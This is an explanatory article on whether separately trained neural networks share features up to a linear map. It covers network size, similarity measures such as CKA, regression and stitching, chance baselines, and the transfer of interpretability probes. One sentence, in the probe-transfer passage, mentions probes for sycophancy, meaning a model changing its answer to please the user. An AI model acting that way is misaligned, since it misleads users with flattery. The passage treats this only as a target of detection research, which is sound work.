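# Network depth, capacity and the linear alignment of features between neural networks

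## Width, depth, capacity and the claim about linear features

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using examples. Two networks trained separately on the same task, such as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, end up with different weights, but the quantities they compute internally, called features, are often related. In linear alignment, a linear map, which computes weighted sums, can predict many of one network's features from the other's. One explanation is that a wide or deep network has more capacity than its task needs, and networks with spare capacity learn features that match more closely. A related idea is that depth simplifies the features inside a single network, so that a concept such as "this sentence is true" corresponds to one direction.

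### Layers, units and size

A network computes in steps called layers, each made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation. A layer's activations for one input form a vector, called the layer's representation, or features, of that input.

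Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of successive layers. The image classifier that Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, studied has a depth of eight. Its width runs from 96 in the first layer to 4,096 in two of the later ones. (In image networks a unit usually means a channel: one small filter that the layer applies at every position in the picture.)

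Capacity is the range of functions a network can fit as its weights vary. It grows with width, which adds features side by side, and with depth, which lets later features build on earlier ones. Spare capacity is capacity beyond what the task and training data require, so the same network can have plenty on a small dataset and none on a large one. Training the same architecture on the same data from two seeds, or random starting points, gives two independently trained networks.

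### From matching units to fitting a linear map

The obvious way to compare two such networks is unit by unit, and it fails for a simple reason. A network with one hidden layer of d units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_dσ(w_d·x + b_d),

where σ is the nonlinear function, w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and the constant of unit j, and a_j holds its outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so anyone can shuffle the units and keep the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! such orderings, which for 96 units is about 10¹⁵⁰. ReLU units have a further freedom, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out: multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number, divide its outgoing weights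 by the same number, and the output stays put. The seventeenth unit of one network therefore has no reason to resemble the seventeenth unit of another.

Li and colleagues tested whether networks trained from different random seeds differ only in the order of their units. They trained four networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. The four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. For a pair of networks, they correlated every unit in one with every unit in the same layer of the other and looked for each unit's best match. Many first-layer units had a nearly perfect match, but 17% had none with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

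They offered a hypothesis for some of the failures. Suppose one network uses six filters for human faces and the other covers the same range of variation with five. A one-to-one matching will always leave one filter unpaired, although each of the six may well be a weighted sum of the five. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a later theoretical paper, similarly holds that a hard task constrains the computation, but that many weight settings can carry it out because units can be permuted, rescaled, redundant or unused.

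Li and colleagues replaced the one-to-one pairing with a linear mapping layer and penalised it for using many units. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units from one network was enough to predict a unit in the other fairly well. In the second layer, the average was 2.5. They concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but represent them with different basis vectors. In layers three to five, the mapping predicted units poorly even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why.

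A year earlier, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, gave a better reason than convenience for choosing a linear map. If a representation preserves all the information in an image, some map from it to any other representation must exist, because one could recover the image and compute the other representation from that. The existence of a map therefore proves very little by itself, so its simplicity matters. A linear map is a natural standard because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input and can absorb any invertible linear change to that input into its weights.

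Their test of equivalence joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier on which Li and colleagues modelled their networks. They trained a small linear "stitching" layer between the two halves to make the hybrid classify well. Without this layer, the hybrid's error exceeded 99%. With it, and with lower layers from a similar network trained on the same photographs, the error was 43% when the networks were joined after the first layer, the same as AlexNet's. It was 46% after layers two, three and four, and 50% after layer five. When the lower layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error after layer five reached 65%. Later layers therefore depend more on the task than early ones, which are close to interchangeable.

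The two studies disagree somewhat about layer four, where Li and colleagues could barely predict the activations and Lenc and Vedaldi lost three percentage points. This is probably partly because a stitched classifier needs only the parts of the representation that its upper layers use, while a regression has to account for all of it. Lenc and Vedaldi also took their features before the ReLU, having found linear maps harder to learn after it, whereas Li and colleagues took theirs after.

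### Three claims

Discussions of size and linear features tend to mix up three claims:

- (a) Larger networks are more linearly alignable with each other than smaller ones.
- (b) Depth has this effect separately from width and from accuracy.
- (c) Deeper networks encode concepts more linearly, each as one consistent direction in a single network's representation.

The longer journal version of the stitching work, *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018), contains an early finding related to claim (a). Lenc and Vedaldi joined AlexNet to VGG16, a deeper network, and VGG16 to ResNet-50, which is deeper still. Deeper and larger representations tended to "cover" for shallower and smaller ones, but the reverse often failed. AlexNet's upper layers even did better on VGG16's features than on AlexNet's own, with an error of 34.9%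 against 42.5%. There were exceptions, and a layer's spatial resolution predicted compatibility better than its depth did. The result also concerns whether a large network's features can replace a small one's, whereas claim (a) is about two large networks matching each other.

Recent evidence on language models is mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 23 of them and finds that, in late layers, larger models are more similar in which inputs are near neighbours. For the activations themselves, the 95% interval for the rise in this similarity per tenfold increase in parameters is 0.006 to 0.113, so the effect could be tiny. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) find that after correcting for width and the choice of layers, the scaling trend largely disappears for global similarity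 but remains for neighbours. Neither result measures how well a fitted linear map predicts new activations.

Tests of claim (b) can also mislead because researchers often score two networks by their best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the highest score tends to rise as more pairs are compared, even when the representations are unrelated.

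Claim (c) belongs to a separate literature on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and test dataset. Claim (c) is comparative, so testing it requires holding all of these fixed except the model's depth.

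### Alignment without linear concepts, and the reverse

Neither claim (a) nor claim (c) implies the other. Let u and v be independent quantities, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Network A has two units and stores (u, v). Network B stores the same pair, possibly reordered or rotated. A linear map converts one representation into the other without error, so the alignment is perfect.

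Now take the concept c = uv, which is +1 when u and v agree and −1 when they differ. Any linear score on A's representation has the form w₁u + w₂v + b. Its covariance with c is

w₁E[u²v] + w₂E[uv²] = w₁E[v] + w₂E[u] = 0,

whatever the weights. In a picture, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square and c picks out one diagonal. No straight line separates that diagonal from the other one, and the best line gets three corners out of four. The networks match perfectly, and neither encodes c as a direction.

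Something very similar happened with a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear classifiers reading its activations could tell black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead classified stones by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A stone's colour is the product of whose stone it is and which colour moves next, just as c is the product of u and v.

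For the reverse case, suppose networks A and B both encode a concept c as a direction. A also stores 99 other quantities, and B stores 99 different ones. If all of these quantities, including c, are independent and have equal variance, the best linear map from A to B recovers only c, which accounts for 1% of B's variance.

Suppose a linear map recovers network A's representation h_A exactly from network B's representation h_B, so that h_A = N h_B + k. Then any concept that A encodes as a direction is also a direction in B, because a linear score w·h_A on A equals (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant. This does not show whether A encoded the concept linearly in the first place, or whether more layers would have made that more likely.

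### Why accuracy has to match

Larger networks are usually more accurate, and higher accuracy can by itself make networks more alike. If two networks each classify 60% of inputs correctly, they may both be right on as few as 20%. At 95% each, they must both be right on at least 90%. Layers near the output have to encode the answer, so higher accuracy alone may make their representations converge. In the experiments of Lenc and Vedaldi, the error fell from 42.6% for AlexNet to 28.5% for VGG16 and 24.6% for ResNet-50. Any advantage of the deeper networks could come from their depth, overall size or accuracy, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. Li and colleagues compared four networks that scored within 0.2 points of one another, but all four were the same size, so their comparison can't show the effect of size.

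The remedy is to compare networks that differ in width or depth but reach about the same accuracy. But if the task is easy enough that every size does equally well, the larger networks have more spare capacity, and stopping the larger networks early means comparing them at a different stage of training.

Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equal alignment. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) finds groups of networks with the same error on new data but different degrees of alignment, and cases where the better-performing group is less aligned. The paper analyzes a linear setting without hidden width or depth, but it does show that comparing networks matched on accuracy can still reveal differences in alignment.

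Research on how well language models predict human brain activity faces the same confound. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work in which predictions improve with model size but can get worse when the hidden state grows without better performance. In one study that controlled for dimensionality, the apparent benefit of scale shrank or reversed.

### What interpretability stands to gain

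Interpretability researchers study what a network's activations represent, with tools that are tied to one network's coordinates. A probe is a linear score, fitted on labelled examples, that detects a concept in the activations. A feature dictionary is a long list of directions, usually learned by a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions on the list. Dictionaries in particular take a lot of compute to train. If linear alignability improves with size, researchers could build these tools on one large model and transfer them to the next.

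Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this between smaller and larger language models of the same family. A small model's dictionary, carried over by a linear map plus an offset, worked better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the large model. Using it as a starting point for further training cut the computation needed to reach high quality by 30–50%. Part of the shortfall arises because the transferred directions span no more dimensions than the small model has. Differences in ability between the models also limit the transfer. When Chen and colleagues fed the activations of GPT-2 small into the upper layers of GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone.

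Probes transfer well even between model families. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment among three models from different developers, using maps fitted on neutral text, and the probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions, which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, kept less of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 pairs.

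A good linear fit doesn't guarantee a useful transfer, however. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) transferred probes among six models using a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. More flexible maps predicted the target model's activations better but transferred the probes less well, because they distorted the probes by shrinking some directions more than others. Transfer also depended on the kind of concept. Probes for properties of the input kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance performance on several tasks. For sycophancy, where the label depends on whether the target model changes its answer to please the user, one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the angle between two models' directions for the same concept was also a poor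 guide to whether a probe still worked.

Dictionaries trained separately on two networks can disagree even where a linear map between the networks is exact, because the features a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on its random seed. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) cites work in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds learned disjoint sets of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which trained 21 autoencoders on each layer of GPT-2, finds both stable and unstable features, with the stable ones more common in later layers. Chen and colleagues avoided this source of disagreement by using the linear map to transfer a single dictionary from one network to the other.

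## Measuring whether two networks match up to a linear map

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same n inputs and record one layer's activations from each in tables X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every unit. They subtract each column's mean to remove constant offsets, then compute a single similarity score from the two tables. There are dozens of ways to compute this score, and they often give conflicting results because each score is unaffected by a different set of changes to the features, and some scores rise with a network's size even when the networks' features are unrelated.

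### The main measures

Linear regression tests alignability most directly. It finds the matrix B that brings XB as close as possible to Y on one set of inputs, and then tries the same B on new ones:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries, and X and Y hold the new inputs. A score of 1 is perfect prediction, and a map that does no better than guessing each unit's average scores 0. Any invertible linear change to X leaves the score as it was, because B can undo the change. The score tolerates less in Y. Rotating Y or rescaling all of it makes no difference, but stretching one direction gives that direction more weight. (Some researchers average a separate R² for each unit instead, which weights the units equally.) A high score shows that X contains most of Y's variance in a form that weighted sums can read. It shows nothing about the opposite direction,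 so a claim that two networks match needs both.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two tables symmetrically. It picks a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible, then another pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on until one table has no directions left. The usual score is the average correlation. Invertible linear transformations of either table don't change it, so a high score shows that the two layers span nearly the same space of directions. But CCA gives a direction with a millionth of the variance as much weight as the largest one. A variant called SVCCA discards the low-variance directions first, and another, PWCCA, gives them less weight.

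*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that once layers have as many independent directions as there are inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear changes gives the same score whatever the features are. A very wide layer can easily meet this condition.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis is stricter about the map, allowing only a rotation or reflection R. It finds the R that minimizes ‖Y − XR‖ and reports the remaining distance. Researchers usually rescale the two tables to the same overall size first, so that uniform scaling doesn't affect the result either. Rotations and reflections preserve distances between inputs, so a small remainder shows that the two layers arrange the inputs in nearly the same shape.

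Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, fits no map at all. Within each network, it takes the dot product between the representations of every two inputs, as a measure of how alike the network makes them. It then compares the two sets of dot products. The same number comes out of a formula in the units:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

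Rotating a network's features or scaling them uniformly does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. A high score means that inputs that are similar in one network are mostly similar in the other, with high-variance directions affecting the score most.

Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity to stretching an advantage. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different seeds tend to share the directions with the most variance. A measure that ignores scale would give the same score to two networks that agree only on their highest-variance directions and to two that agree only on their lowest-variance ones. The counterargument, from the previous section, is that the next layer can absorb any invertible linear change. Both points are correct, but a low CKA score does not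 show whether a linear map exists, which is the question here.

The fifth measure is stitching, the method of Lenc and Vedaldi, which uses a linear map to connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. The score is the hybrid's accuracy relative to the network that supplied the upper layers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of finding the map. Direct matching fits it to reproduce the activations the upper layers normally receive, which is the regression above. Task loss matching trains it to make the hybrid give the right answers. Either way, the score is unaffected by invertible linear changes to the lower network's features and by anything the upper layers ignore. A high score shows that the upper layers can do the task with a linear function of the other network's features.

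Studies of network size also use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they list its k nearest neighbours (often ten) in each network, then average the share that appears on both lists. The score depends only on which inputs are close to which. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a nonlinear distortion that keeps distances in the same order leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can still lower CKA. High overlap is therefore no evidence of a linear map. Two networks related by a linear map can also have low overlap, because stretching one direction can change which inputs are nearest.

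### A worked example

Let network A again store (u, v), two independent quantities that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Suppose first that network B stores (u, 3v). Multiplying A's second unit by 3 gives B exactly, so R² is 1 in both directions, and so is every canonical correlation. No rotation will do it, because B's points form a long rectangle and A's form a square. Even after the best uniform rescaling, which doubles A, the differences are −u and v, with a total variance of 2 out of B's 10. A rotation with rescaling therefore explains 80% of the variance. For CKA, the covariances between the networks are 1 and 3, those within A are 1 and 1, and those within B are 1 and 9, which gives

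CKA = (1² + 3²) / (√(1² + 1²) · √(1² + 9²)) = 10 / (√2 · √82) ≈ 0.78.

Now let B store (u, uv). As the previous section showed, no weighted sum of u and v helps predict uv, so a linear map from A predicts B's first unit perfectly and its second not at all, and the mean R² is 0.5. The two networks still hold the same information, since multiplying B's two units gives v, but a linear map cannot multiply units.

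| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | A against (u, 3v) | A against (u, uv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, mean R² on new inputs | Any invertible linear change to the predicting network | 1 | 0.5 |
| CCA, mean correlation | Any invertible linear change to either network | 1 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes, share of variance explained | Rotation, uniform rescaling | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling | 0.78 | 0.5 |
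| Stitching, trained on the task | Any invertible linear change to the lower network; anything the upper layers ignore | No loss | No loss if the task needs only u |

The result also depends on how R² is averaged over units. If B stores (u, 3uv), the mean R² of its two units is still 0.5, but the pooled R² falls to 0.1 because the unit the linear map can't predict now has nine-tenths of the total variance.

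Real networks show the same ordering. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds the highest similarity when the map can be any linear map plus an offset, less when it can only rotate and rescale, and least when it can only rotate. CKA closely follows the score for rotation with rescaling. The paper also finds that stitching is often asymmetric, meaning one network's features predict the other's well but not the reverse, and it recommends testing both directions.

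### How stitching can mislead

Stitching is appealing because it tests whether one network can use another's features. But training the connecting layer on the task rewards any output that makes the upper layers produce the correct answer, even if it doesn't resemble their normal input.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a very simple check of whether similarity measures can match a layer to itself. They trained ten ResNet-18s (a common convolutional network) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in the same network. CKA, Procrustes, PWCCA and direct matching picked the right layer every time. Task-trained stitching did so in 63.75% of cases for the ResNets and 24.17% for the transformers. Its connecting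 layers started from the direct match, which passes the test, so the task training caused the errors. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations, and they conclude that the stitches tend to produce abnormal ones that happen to give good accuracy.

Another test was whether each measure could identify the corresponding layer in a network trained from a different seed. For ResNets, CKA succeeded 96% of the time. Direct matching, scored by its error in reproducing the activations, succeeded 92.5% of the time. The rates were 35% for task-trained stitching, 19% for Procrustes and 12.5% for PWCCA. For transformers, no measure scored above 35%, perhaps because neighbouring layers are too alike to tell apart.

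The accuracy of a stitched network can move in the opposite direction from the other measures. Csiszárik and colleagues followed a stitch through training and saw R² and CKA fall while performance improved. R² was bound to fall because the stitch started from the best least-squares fit. In a second experiment, they stitched a network to itself and penalised CKA during training, and CKA dropped below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially unchanged.

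The most damaging evidence comes from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to sort ten plain colours and another to read grey handwritten digits, then stitched the lower layers of the first into the upper layers of the second. The hybrid sorted colours with 100% accuracy, better than the digit network's 99.0% on digits, although none of the images passed through the stitch contained a digit. They then replaced the first network with ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make thousands of examples of each. The stitch worked just as well. They also stitched together an ImageNet classifier and a network that recognises bird song.

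The upper layers of a ten-class classifier need ten separate clusters, and in a high-dimensional space a linear map can usually move any ten cluster centres onto the ten that those layers learned to classify. Successful stitching therefore shows that the lower network separates the classes. Smith and colleagues also tested stitching within ordinary practice, using digits on backgrounds whose colour identified the digit. A network that had learned to go by the colour stitched successfully into one that had learned to go by the shape, at every layer they tried. This addresses a possible objection to the other experiments, that they train the stitch on a different task from the one the upper layers learned, which nobody comparing two ImageNet classifiers would do.

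Other papers report further problems with stitching. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 paper, reported that layers far apart in depth can stitch together with high accuracy. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, shows that a stitch can draw on activity in the lower network that has no effect on that network's own behaviour. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failures to the method ignoring what each network is invariant to, and proposes a corrected version. A failed stitch also doesn't prove that no good map exists, because training may have got stuck before finding one.

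Stitching is still useful for comparing networks of different sizes. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, limits the error a stitched model can make, and suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the stitch has learned by itself. But stitching may improve with width because wide networks separate the classes more cleanly. Cleaner separation alone is less likely to produce a good match when features are compared directly on new inputs.

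### No measure wins everywhere

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to compare 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. A similarity score has no true value to check it against, so they constructed cases with a defensible answer about which networks or layers should be more alike. For example, they trained some networks on correct labels and others on random ones, then checked whether a measure rated networks within a group as more alike than networks from different groups. They did the same with networks that could or could not rely on a planted shortcut, and with networks trained with different amounts of data augmentation. They also tested whether similarity falls with the distance between layers, and whether it tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions.

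No measure did well in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was always in the top half, and linear regression was in the middle, between tenth and fourteenth. Similarity scores also correlated poorly with differences in accuracy. Among ResNet-18s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet that differed only in their seed, CKA's correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.36, where 1 is ideal. Among BERT language models classifying film reviews, it was −0.06.

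The middling result for regression has limited relevance here because the benchmark scores measures on how well they tell differently trained networks apart, and a linear map may well exist between networks that a good measure should distinguish on that test. Klabunde and colleagues also compared only final hidden layers. Still, their finding means that a trend in one measure needs to be confirmed in another before anyone treats it as a fact about networks.

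### Width and the chance baseline

Comparing networks of different sizes raises a more basic problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) reports that several popular scores are positive even for unrelated networks, and that this chance level rises with width.

Take two layers of pure noise, each with d units, where every activation is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1. Their true covariance is zero. In a sample of n inputs, though, each unit in one layer has some small accidental covariance with each unit in the other, and CKA squares these before adding them, so they can't cancel. Each square averages 1/(n − 1), and there are d² of them, for a total of about d²/n. By the same reasoning, the denominator of CKA comes to about d + d²/n. The ratio is

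(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, this calculation gives networks that share nothing a CKA of about 0.2 when their layers have 256 units, 0.5 when they have 1,024 and 0.8 when they have 4,096. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) applies to CKA an approximation from the statistics literature that reduces to nearly the same formula when the widths are equal. Trained layers have most of their variance in relatively few directions. The chance level depends on this effective dimension, so it is usually lower than the number of units suggests.

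Measured CKA is also inflated when the networks really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share a fixed proportion of their signal, the measured CKA tends to 1 as width grows with n fixed, whatever the true value. If we extend the calculation above to this case, a true CKA of 0.25 measured on 1,024 inputs would come out at about 0.4 with 256 units and about 0.63 with 1,024. A researcher comparing these results would see similarity rise with width even though the true CKA was the same.

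Other measures behave differently. Procrustes similarity has a baseline that grows with width much as CKA's does. The mean canonical correlation between unrelated layers peaks where width equals the number of inputs and then declines, because beyond that point the calculation runs out of independent data. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, and width doesn't come into it. (The number of inputs does. Shi and colleagues show that with k fixed, a larger set of inputs tests agreement at shorter distances, which lowers the overlap.)

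Debiased CKA removes each input's dot product with itself, the source of most of the inflation in ordinary CKA, and scores close to 0 for unrelated layers of any width. Murphy and colleagues compared the two versions on brain recordings of people looking at pictures. Ordinary CKA between brain activity and an image network rose through the network's layers, but it rose in the same way after they shuffled the recordings so that brain responses no longer matched the pictures. For one type of recording, the real and shuffled data gave equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the real data from brain scans. Similarly, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) finds that adding random noise to a language model's features raises their ordinary CKA.

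*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased estimate can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations when researchers record only some of the units. This is mostly a problem in neuroscience, since researchers can record every unit in an artificial network.

### Depth and the best of many layers

Depth inflates scores when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from: M = L_A × L_B for networks with L_A and L_B layers. If chance scores have mean μ and a spread of about σ, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

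μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from two 12-layer networks to two 48-layer ones multiplies the number of pairs by 16, but raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so they don't count as separate attempts. Everything then depends on σ, and in real networks σ may be large, because layers differ in effective dimension and so in their chance level. Deep networks also tend to be wide, which raises μ.

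In a simulation with random layers eight times as wide as the number of inputs, the highest CKA rose steadily as Gröger and colleagues increased the depth from 2 to 128 layers.

### Correcting a score by shuffling

They correct for both effects with null calibration, which works with any measure and requires no formula for the chance level. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is as follows.

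1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the first network's response to one picture now sits beside the second network's response to some other picture, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times or more.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order, and find the value 95% of the way up (the 191st of 201). Call it τ.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative.

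Shuffling leaves each network's width, variances and internal geometry unchanged and removes only the correspondence between the two networks, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. If τ is 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.7 becomes 0.4, and a perfect score remains 1.

When a study reports the best pair of layers, the search for that pair has to be repeated for each shuffle. Each time, the researcher applies one shuffle to all the layers of the second network, recomputes the whole grid of scores and keeps the maximum. The 95th percentile of these maxima becomes τ. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the highest doesn't work, because that selection inflates the score again. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

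Simulated noise may not behave like real features, so Gröger and colleagues checked the width effect on two families of pretrained image networks, DINOv2 and AugReg. They took last-layer features for the same 1,024 images from models of different sizes and computed τ for each pair of models. τ rose with the pair's combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. Neither n nor a search over layers can explain the rise, because n was fixed and only last layers were compared. They describe the models within a family as differing only in width, but the largest ones also have more layers. The experiment establishes that the chance level of CKA rises with model size in real networks, but it does not measure how much similarity those networks truly share.

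### The retest and the reply to it

Gröger, Wen and Brbić used this tool to re-examine the best-known evidence that networks grow more alike with scale, the comparisons between vision and language models behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned pictures, taking the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability.

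| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (on a subset of the models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, but most of the trend in the global measures disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that larger models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry. This slightly overstates the result for linear CKA, where the correlation fell to 0.45, half its original value. But Wu and Khosla's result for pairs of language models is consistent with this conclusion, since the trend there also survived for neighbours and largely vanished for global similarity.

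Shi and colleagues object that the calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model's best layer has a CKA of 0.6 with some vision model and a chance level of 0.2, for a calibrated score of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. A larger model has the same layer and also a very high-dimensional one, with a CKA of 0.55 and a chance level of 0.5. The best raw score is still 0.6, but the best shuffled score is now 0.5, so the calibrated score falls to (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. The larger model scores lower, even though its best layer is just as similar to the vision model, because the chance level now comes from a different layer.

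Something like this seems to happen in practice. For the first LLaMA family of language models, calibrating the maximum CKA changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models, without using any similarity between models. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They reasonably consider global convergence an open question. The retest shows that the highest raw CKA over many layers is not usable evidence for an effect of size, but it does not rule out such an effect.

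### Which results are at risk

Chance similarity is most likely to distort findings that compare raw CKA between networks of different widths on few inputs, or that report the best of many layers. Chance CKA depends on the ratio of width to number of inputs, whether the inputs are images or text. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the noise calculation gives a chance CKA of 0.05 for a layer of 512 units. But if a researcher treats every position in a convolutional layer as a separate unit, 64 channels on a 16-by-16 grid make 16,384 columns, and the same formula gives 0.62. The true figure would be well below that, since neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, but it could still be large enough to produce a trend.

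The retest compared vision models with language models. These pairs have low similarity, so chance can account for much of their score. Two networks trained on the same task from different seeds are far more alike. Csiszárik and colleagues found that CKA after stitching averaged 0.92 for ResNets. Chance contributes less to a high score, although it can still distort a comparison between 0.85 and 0.92.

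Gröger and colleagues did not test held-out regression. Unlike raw CKA, it guards against chance matches in wide layers, because a fit to noise fails on new inputs. For unrelated Gaussian layers with 256 units and 1,024 training inputs, R² would average 0.25 on the inputs used for fitting, and with 1,023 units or more it would be 1. On new inputs, the 256-unit layer would average about −0.33, which is worse than guessing the mean. These figures are also calculated. Chance therefore lowers the held-out scores of wide networks, so any rise with width must be large enough to outweigh this effect. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the score for unrelated layers closer to zero.

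The protection against the depth effect fails if we choose the best pair of layers on the same inputs we use to compute the final score, so the choice needs separate inputs. It also doesn't correct for width. A wide layer gives the regression more features to combine, so it can predict a target better even if it hasn't learned the same features as the other network.

A high held-out R² also doesn't show that training produced the match. Suppose two untrained layers multiply the same input by different random matrices, before any ReLU. If both layers are at least as wide as the input, each one determines the input completely, so a linear map converts one into the other without error and held-out R² is 1. Shuffling won't expose this, because the two layers do correspond input by input. A study has to run the same regression between untrained networks of the same width to find out how much training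 adds.

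## What happens to the match as networks get wider

The usual test of claim (a) is to train several copies of a network at each of several widths, changing only the seed between copies of the same width, and to compare those copies. In almost every experiment, the wider copies match each other better. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the networks were equally accurate and whether the ratio of width to number of inputs stayed fixed, since the chance level of CKA and some other scores rises with that ratio.

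### Experiments with image classifiers

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The standard version has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last three. They multiplied the width of every layer by one of 13 factors, from 0.25 to 7, and trained five networks from different random seeds at each size. They compared the final layers of same-size networks using PWCCA, a weighted variant of CCA. Larger networks converged to solutions much more similar to each other than smaller networks did.

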